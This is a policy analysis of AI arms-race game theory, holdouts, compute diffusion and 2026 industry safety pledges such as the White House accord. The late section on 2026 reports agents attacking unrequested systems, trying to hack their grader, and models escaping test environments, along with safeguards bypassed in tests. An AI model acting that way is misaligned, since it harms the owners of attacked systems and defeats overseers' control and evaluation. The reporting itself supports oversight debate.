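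Both problems apply to a promise not to build AGI. A government has a reason to exaggerate its fear of AI if that might make its rival stop, so even a sincere government may struggle to prove its fear is real. At p = 5% it also has a commitment problem, because it could gain 50 by secretly breaking its promise. At p = 20% it would lose 100 on average by cheating, so it would keep its word if it trusted the other side to do the same. Verification without penalties could then be enough, as long as it raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint above 26%. At p = 5%, however, a state has the most to gain from cheating when it is certain of its rival's restraint.

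### Detection and penalties

When cheating is tempting, an agreement needs a reasonable chance of catching it and a penalty for it. Let q be the chance that inspectors discover a secret project in time to stop it, and F the penalty, on the same scale as the other scores. At p = 5%, a cheater gains 50 if nobody notices and loses F if somebody does. Cheating stops paying when q × F exceeds (1 − q) × 50, or equivalently when

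q > 50 ÷ (50 + F).

Deterring cheating requires a detection chance above 50% if the penalty is 50, but only above 10% if the penalty is 450. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspections. Since perfect verification is impossible, Wagman likewise argues that a pact between the United States and China should make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

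The penalty deters only if the cheater believes someone will impose it. If a state thinks it has a one in ten chance of suffering the penalty of 450 if caught, the expected penalty is 45, and inspectors need a detection chance of about 53% to deter cheating. A threat is easier to believe when the punisher would be better off carrying it out. Sanctions that hurt both economies, or a military strike that might start a war, may leave the punisher worse off.

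At p = 5%, a state's threat to return to the race is believable, because if it finds its rival building, it scores −90 by joining in and −140 by staying out. For the cheater, a race is equivalent to a penalty of 90, which deters cheating if the chance of detection is above about 36%. An agreement of this kind can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given how the others will respond to a breach, so no world government has to police it.

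The threat to race also has weaknesses. The cheater starts with a lead, so it loses less than 90 in the race. It may also expect the other state not to carry out the threat, because once inspectors expose the project, both states would be better off returning to mutual restraint than racing.

An agreement can be stronger when two states face the same choice many times, because each may give up a gain today to keep the other's cooperation tomorrow. Limits on successive generations of AI could work this way, with each side checking the other's conduct before accepting the next limit. But the threat of losing future cooperation does not deter a state that expects its current project to produce AGI and put it permanently ahead.

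The inspectors' chance of catching a project in time depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability after it starts to cheat. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have a 47% chance of noticing it within six months and a 52% chance within seven. With a penalty of 50, cheating would therefore be worthwhile if the breakout time were six months but not seven. The victims also need time to respond, so an agreement that lets states stop just short of AGI requires much faster inspection than one that keeps them years away.

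Inspections that begin too late may even speed up the race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to AGI, since each can see that it has time for safety work. But a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. To leave more time, Wagman proposes that both sides agree in advance to slow down or pause when certain warning signs appear, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, before either reaches a dangerous capability.

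### Inspections that reveal too much

Since cheating is easier to deter when inspectors see more, states might be expected to open everything to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they usually don't. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other decides whether to make a deal with it, attack it or arm in response. The first state keeps a deal if

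δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheater can expect from conflict once armed, V is what it can expect after punishment, and k is the cost of arming. δ is the weight a state gives to the next period. The left-hand side is what the cheater risks losing, and the right-hand side is what it hopes to gain. Detection has to be better when arming is quicker or more valuable.

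Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, the states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. For AI, this assumes that a state could restart its own programme at once, which it could not do if it had dismantled its chips or dispersed its researchers.

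Real inspections also reveal other things. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons at a military base may learn how to attack it. A deal therefore also has to meet a security requirement. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If a deal can't meet both requirements, no deal is possible, even between states that would both be better off with one.

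Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections did not reassure other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in great-power negotiations between the world wars and in superpower negotiations during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off has therefore been important historically, but how severe it would be for AI depends on what inspectors would have to see.

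The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity looks like permitted ones or takes place near other secrets. Plants that produce nuclear material are large and few, so inspecting them exposes relatively little, but checking that nobody turns existing material into bombs might mean searching many military bases. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work identically. Checking compliance could therefore expose both economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Inspection methods that confirm compliance without revealing anything else would also help.

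Persuasion can also ease the trade-off. In the illustration, a state that would otherwise face a race should accept losing up to 90 points' worth of secrets to inspections when p is 5%, and up to 225 when p is 20%. But it will still refuse inspections if it expects the inspecting state to use those secrets to attack.

### What the model leaves out

With more than two builders, each state would have to count on several rivals to hold back. Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one of two governments puts it at 20% and the other at 5%. The second builds whatever the first does, and if the first knows this, it does better to race too. If a more alarming argument raises the first government's estimate to 60%, that government drops out and leaves the less worried one to build alone.

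A government may also think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In the illustration, a 10-percentage-point difference in the risk of catastrophe adds 90 points to the value of winning, almost as much as the prize itself. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium". It grows with how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be, so the governments most afraid of AI may race hardest.

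Real rivals are also unequal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state may pause while the one behind races to overtake it. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because the truce preserves the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is greatest near parity, but their formulas partly support the essay. Evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, while for a state far behind the threshold can be as high as 4.2 times. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

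The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but leaders who face an election may choose a policy that helps them win rather than one that makes their country safer. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, however, describes how the political uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

Finally, the model assumes nobody makes mistakes. Coe and Vaynman likewise allow inspectors to miss violations but never to report one that did not happen. If inspectors had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, they would have a 40% chance of at least one within a decade. A state that responded to any alarm by racing could destroy an agreement both sides had kept. The state could wait for a second inspection, but if the alarm was real and the breakout time short, the cheater might finish first.

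## Holdouts and the growing number of actors able to build AGI

Two states that trust each other can both refrain from building dangerous AI, but their trust does not stop a third state from building it. A holdout is an actor that is able to build dangerous AI and rejects the agreed restraint. If a single unsafe AGI could kill everyone, one holdout can undo the restraint of all the others. Persuading most of the capable actors may then only delay the danger. The length of the delay depends on how many actors are capable and how quickly others become so.

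### The arithmetic of one exception

If each actor able to build AGI independently has a 5% chance of staying unpersuaded, the chance that all N actors are persuaded is 0.95^N. That is 77% for 5 actors, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. An argument that persuaded 95% of its audience would be far more effective than anything in the persuasion experiments, but it would probably still leave at least one holdout among 50 actors.

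The same calculation applies over time. If five actors each have a 5% chance per year of abandoning their restraint, the chance that all five keep it for ten years is also 8%. These are the chances that restraint holds, not that humanity survives, because a defector might fail to build AGI or might build it safely.

Reducing the number of capable actors helps about as much as persuading them better. With 50 actors who each have a 0.5% chance of defecting, the chance that none does is 78%, almost the same as with 5 actors at 5%. Governments can reduce the number by law. If twenty companies are based in two countries whose governments are able and willing to restrain them, a halt depends on two decisions rather than twenty.

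Real actors don't decide independently, because they read the same research and hear about the same accidents. The table compares three assumptions, all with an average defection rate of 5%. In the middle case, the shared evidence is equally likely to be clear or unclear. Each actor has a 1% chance of defecting if it is clear and a 9% chance if it is unclear.

| Capable actors | Independent decisions | Partly shared evidence | All decide alike |
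|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 79% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 48% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 31% | 95% |

Shared evidence helps most when there are many actors, so a public demonstration that every developer finds convincing could be more useful than many private conversations. But if all developers rely on the same safety test and it wrongly passes a dangerous design, many may go ahead at once.

### The unilateralist's curse

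Actors also judge the danger differently, and the one with the most favourable view of the consequences is the most likely to build AGI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even when everybody means well.

In their model, any one of N agents can launch an initiative alone, and each wants to launch it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows its true value, V*. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. When the initiative is actually harmful, so that V* is negative, an agent launches it by mistake if the error is larger than −V*. The probability of this is

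p = 1 − F(−V*),

where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. The probability that at least one agent makes the mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent deciding alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more reliable, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, becomes more inflated. The same thing happens in an auction when the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

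The model leaves out self-interest. AI developers can also gain money and power by going ahead, which makes the problem worse.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Another example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know its design, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive* magazine then pieced the design together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would.

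Agents can reduce the problem by sharing their data and reasoning, although Bostrom and colleagues note that people with all the relevant facts often still disagree. Agents can also correct for the curse without communicating if each asks what the initiative would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. In one worked example, this means acting only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the curse. But every capable actor has to make this correction, and a developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has little inclination to discount its own judgment.

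Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting without general consent often benefits society. This is a good reason not to give everyone a veto over new ideas, particularly when people can undo their mistakes. The argument is much weaker for AGI if the first serious mistake would be irreversible.

The curse also works in reverse when one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. The government most pessimistic about an AI treaty could then block it even if it were worthwhile. Letting the treaty take effect without full membership avoids this, but leaves the holdouts free to build AGI.

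### Why holdouts hold out

Evidence is most useful with actors who don't believe in the danger. The Chinese company Moonshot measured how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro model could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and reduced that ability before publishing the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusual for a product launch. No treaty required the reduction, which suggests that evidence about a model's abilities can influence a developer that has made no commitments to its rivals. The sacrifice was limited, however, since the model remained close to the best American models at other work.

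Some developers accept that AGI is dangerous but think their own method is safe. Neither general warnings nor assurances that their rivals have stopped will persuade them to stop. Someone has to show them the flaw in their particular design, as Mayer hoped an AI might do. The unilateralist's curse is especially troublesome here because, among many developers with different methods, the one that goes ahead is likely to have greatly overrated the safety of its own.

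An actor that distrusts its rivals may already be convinced of the danger. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Good evidence about the German programme might have changed his decision in 1939, whereas a stronger argument about the horrors of nuclear weapons would have made little difference.

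Similar distrust exists over AI. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, mocks the three leading American companies for calling for a brake on advanced AI while taking turns releasing the strongest model. The natural remedy is assurance, meaning credible evidence that the others have stopped. More speeches about the danger could deepen the distrust if the speakers keep building advanced AI.

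Other holdouts may accept the risk knowingly. A ruler might agree that AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still want it, because the possible benefits seem worth the gamble or because the ruler expects to die soon anyway. Such a ruler has made no factual error to correct, though argument may still change what the ruler values. A deal could work if the ruler wants something that others can supply without AGI, such as medical research or security guarantees, but if not, coercion is the only remaining option.

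Actors who hope for an advantage over others can respond to payment, including a share of the benefits from AI, or to penalties that outweigh the gain. But if countries pay a holdout not to build AGI, others have a reason to get close to building it too and ask for the same deal.

Coercion can in principle reach every kind of holdout, if others can find the project and are strong enough to stop it. But they may be unable to stop a nuclear-armed state or find a small, secret group. Holdouts can also misstate their motives. A company that wants a lead can say it only fears its rivals, and refusing inspections would not prove that it was lying, because honest companies also have secrets to protect.

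### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, give some indication of how quickly AI capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Some earlier flagships had comparable lags at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

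Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lags may be longer.

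Most of these estimates therefore fall between two and ten months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof of how quickly an American lead can shrink. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model rivalling the best American ones on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not specifically test cyber capabilities, and Barry's October estimate is still at the lower end of Amodei's range.

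Such a lag limits the value of restraint by a single developer, as the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model in the spring of 2026 and describes it as the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu had released a model with similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the Zhipu model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

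Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other evidence supports their account of what GLM-5.3 can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six versions of Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 per version. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders some months' head start, but it could not stop others from gaining the capability.

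### Copying a model and reaching a new frontier

Anyone who downloads a model that can write exploits can misuse it, so a very large number of actors could pose that kind of danger. Far fewer can build a model more capable than any that exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up, and considers two ways of catching up besides inventing better methods.

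Developers can imitate published or leaked ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Developers can also train their models on the output of stronger ones (distillation). Epoch AI thinks this might cut the compute they need several times over. It guesses, on limited evidence, that imitation and distillation together only partly close a tenfold compute gap.

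Followers can also innovate. According to 佘, Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture and denies copying existing models. K3's successor improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot has an interest in denying copying, but the later improvement suggests that the company does not depend entirely on its rivals' output.

If the leading companies stopped, followers would have no new models from them to learn from and would have to pay for their own failed experiments. A halt among a few leaders might therefore slow everyone, if AGI is still well beyond existing models. It would be much less effective if someone could reach AGI by modifying or combining models already downloaded, because nobody can recall published weights.

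Companies choose whether to publish their models' weights, and some have changed their minds. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive had called open models the path forward in 2024, but the company was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Persuading the few developers of leading open-weight models to keep dangerous ones private could slow the spread considerably, though it would not affect models already released.

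### Why a fixed limit weakens

Training methods also improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They placed models on a common capability scale and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the same capability needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute. With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this is a factor of about 6.

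At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, in three years. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would then take about 5 × 10^23. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, the run would now need about 29,000 chips for 100 days, enough to fill a large data centre. Three years later it would need about 140, which would fit in 18 standard eight-chip servers.

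A fixed compute limit, like the thresholds in some draft treaties, would thus become weaker every year. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly and supervise owners of fewer and fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow or start out large. Hardware is also getting cheaper. The paper estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which, combined with sixfold yearly efficiency gains, would cut the cost of the same training run about 475-fold in three years.

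The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because they could estimate k from only three families of models. After three years, the requirement in the example could be anywhere from the original 10^26 FLOP to less than 10^21. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would put the requirement at about 4 × 10^24. The rate may also depend on the size of the model, so a trend measured in large training runs may not hold for small ones.

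A halt could also change how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI observes that companies use most of their compute for experiments, often to check whether new methods still work at larger scale, and that some innovations save more compute in larger models. Banning large experiments might therefore slow the improvement that weakens the ban. However, AI systems that do research could speed it up, especially if the ban still allowed people to use existing models for research.

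### How concentrated the hardware is

For now, most of the world's AI hardware is in very few places. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

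China cannot easily escape this position by making its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute, and they consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. One obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips require. In a fuller report, Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

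These figures are strong evidence against the idea that almost anyone will soon be able to train the most advanced models, but weaker evidence that a determined state could not cross a particular dangerous threshold. Under the same assumptions as before, Horinger's chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks. If the leader made no further progress, sixfold annual efficiency gains would make up for a fourteenfold difference in compute in about a year and a half.

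Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their access through foreign cloud services at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is more than twelve times Horinger's capacity. Renting gives China more computing power than its own data centres provide, but it also lets foreign providers and governments cut off a project if they know what the customer is doing.

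Concentration also matters less if the total supply keeps growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that continued for three years, new installations would be 16 times today's level, so even a small share of the market could contain enough chips for many groups to train models that only the leaders can train now.

### Permanent safety or a shrinking delay

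How long restraint can delay AGI depends on who takes part and what the restraint covers. If a single company withholds a model, others may match it within a few months. If all the leading developers stop, followers have less to copy and less compute to work with, so the delay could last a year or more. Effective control of chips could extend it further. But as long as training methods keep improving, more actors will be able to break the restraint each year, and their projects will be easier to hide.

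The delay would become permanent if training an AGI always required more hardware than an unsupervised group could obtain. Nobody knows whether such a minimum exists or how high it is. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. This does not confirm Bensinger's expectation that someone will eventually train an AGI on a home computer, because training a model takes far more compute than running one. However, the finding means that controls on large data centres cannot contain a dangerous model once its weights are public and it runs on ordinary machines.

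Temporary restraint could still be enough if researchers used the time to find a reliable way to align AGI, or if governments used it to build the means to detect and stop much smaller projects. If people only repeated the original argument to each new actor, it would have to succeed every time. Even with an independent 95% chance of persuading each actor, the chance of persuading all of them is only 36% once there are twenty.

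## What AI companies and governments did after promising restraint

AI companies have promised several times to hold back dangerous systems, usually with no penalty for breaking the promise. These pledges are the closest thing to a real test of persuasion alone. The most informative case came in autumn 2026, when the heads of several leading companies agreed in public that AI was advancing too fast. Their companies kept releasing more capable models, but they had never promised to stop or agreed how much to slow down, so it is hard to say whether anyone broke their word.

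### Earlier pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI that July. No leading developer announced a pause in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter, which he criticized.

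The letter was a weak test of persuasion, because most signatories had no training run to stop and most of those who did were unconvinced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compares doing research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

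At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Most of the large American developers did publish a framework. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, which made a broken promise hard to recognize. Zhipu, a Chinese company that made the promise, later released GLM-5.3, the model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers bypassed in most of their simulated tests. Whether that release broke the promise depends on a threshold that Zhipu was responsible for setting.

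### How the incidents of 2026 changed minds

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

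Other developers had similar, milder problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had gotten beyond its test environment.

Critch had predicted in 2022 that surprising capabilities would convince influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI. The incidents persuaded many insiders too. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Amodei called for the same thing in his essay, published on September 12. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems did more of the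 work of building their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

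Amodei's plan had three steps. In the first, to which Anthropic committed unilaterally, the company would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access who check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that parts of this were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. In the third step, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

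Embedded evaluators can monitor a company, but they don't slow it down. Most of the slowdown would have to come from the second step, which Anthropic could not take alone. Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would gain time without costing companies their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. He was describing an assurance game, in which a company is willing to hold back if its rivals do. Altman and Musk then publicly agreed that development should slow. Such a signal could help companies hold back together, but they did not agree on a specific pace.

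*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) also describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks began before the alarm of September and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business. A body with similar powers over AI developers would go well beyond persuasion, even if the companies had designed it themselves.

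### The White House accord

President Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, resisted the calls to slow down. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and no Chinese developer did.

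The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying the most capable models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Some press coverage, including webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), described the layers as a mandate, which is stronger than the accord's wording. The accord had no dates. A few days later, Trump announced a government task force on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). After meeting the task force, the companies set the deadlines below, which the White House published on December 3.

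| Layer in the September accord | Deadline set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment | Publish a roadmap by December 31; have minimum internal standards by January 31 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by December 31 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31 |
| An independent committee of the board of directors | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

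The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also addresses the summer's incidents directly, with a request that companies prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways" (quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

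No layer of the accord limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could hire the auditor, convene the committee and still double its rate of progress without breaching the accord.

There is also no penalty for ignoring the accord, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has complied. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" bad actors, but this threat was aimed at people who misuse AI and did not protect a careful company from a reckless competitor.

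The same day, opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory review of AI models. The accord may have made the bill easier to reject, because legislators could point to a voluntary solution. But it cannot have been the only reason, because Trump already opposed federal AI legislation and Congress was deadlocked over it.

The people involved disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each called it a start, but Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation that left other questions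 open. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord will have been a first step if that happens, but it could instead satisfy enough politicians to delay the law that would make restraint last.

The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company already had people who noticed the danger, but no one who could make the executives act on the warnings. An internal team of the kind the accord describes would help only if it had that power, or if the executives had become more willing to listen.

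Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary after December and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The companies' deadlines were all still weeks away in early December, so nobody could yet say whether they would be met. Meeting them would show that public attention and a president's request can get companies to set up new procedures, though an auditor's objection to a profitable release would be a harder test.

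### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Someone with an employee's access can follow the work as it happens, while an auditor hired for a single assessment may see mainly what the company has prepared. Amodei describes the evaluators' role as checking and reporting, so they provide verification without enforcement, and they are there because Anthropic invited them.

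That autumn, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

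Readers of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and only an evaluator with access to the withheld material could correct them. The review also gives reason for concern about later models, because reassurance that rests mainly on a model's limited capability weakens as models improve. Twenty days after the review appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable publicly available model at the time. METR had examined the situation in July, so its review does not show that this release was unsafe. Still, the review illustrates the limits of voluntary scrutiny, because an evaluator can call a company's evidence inadequate without obliging the company to wait for better evidence.

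Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

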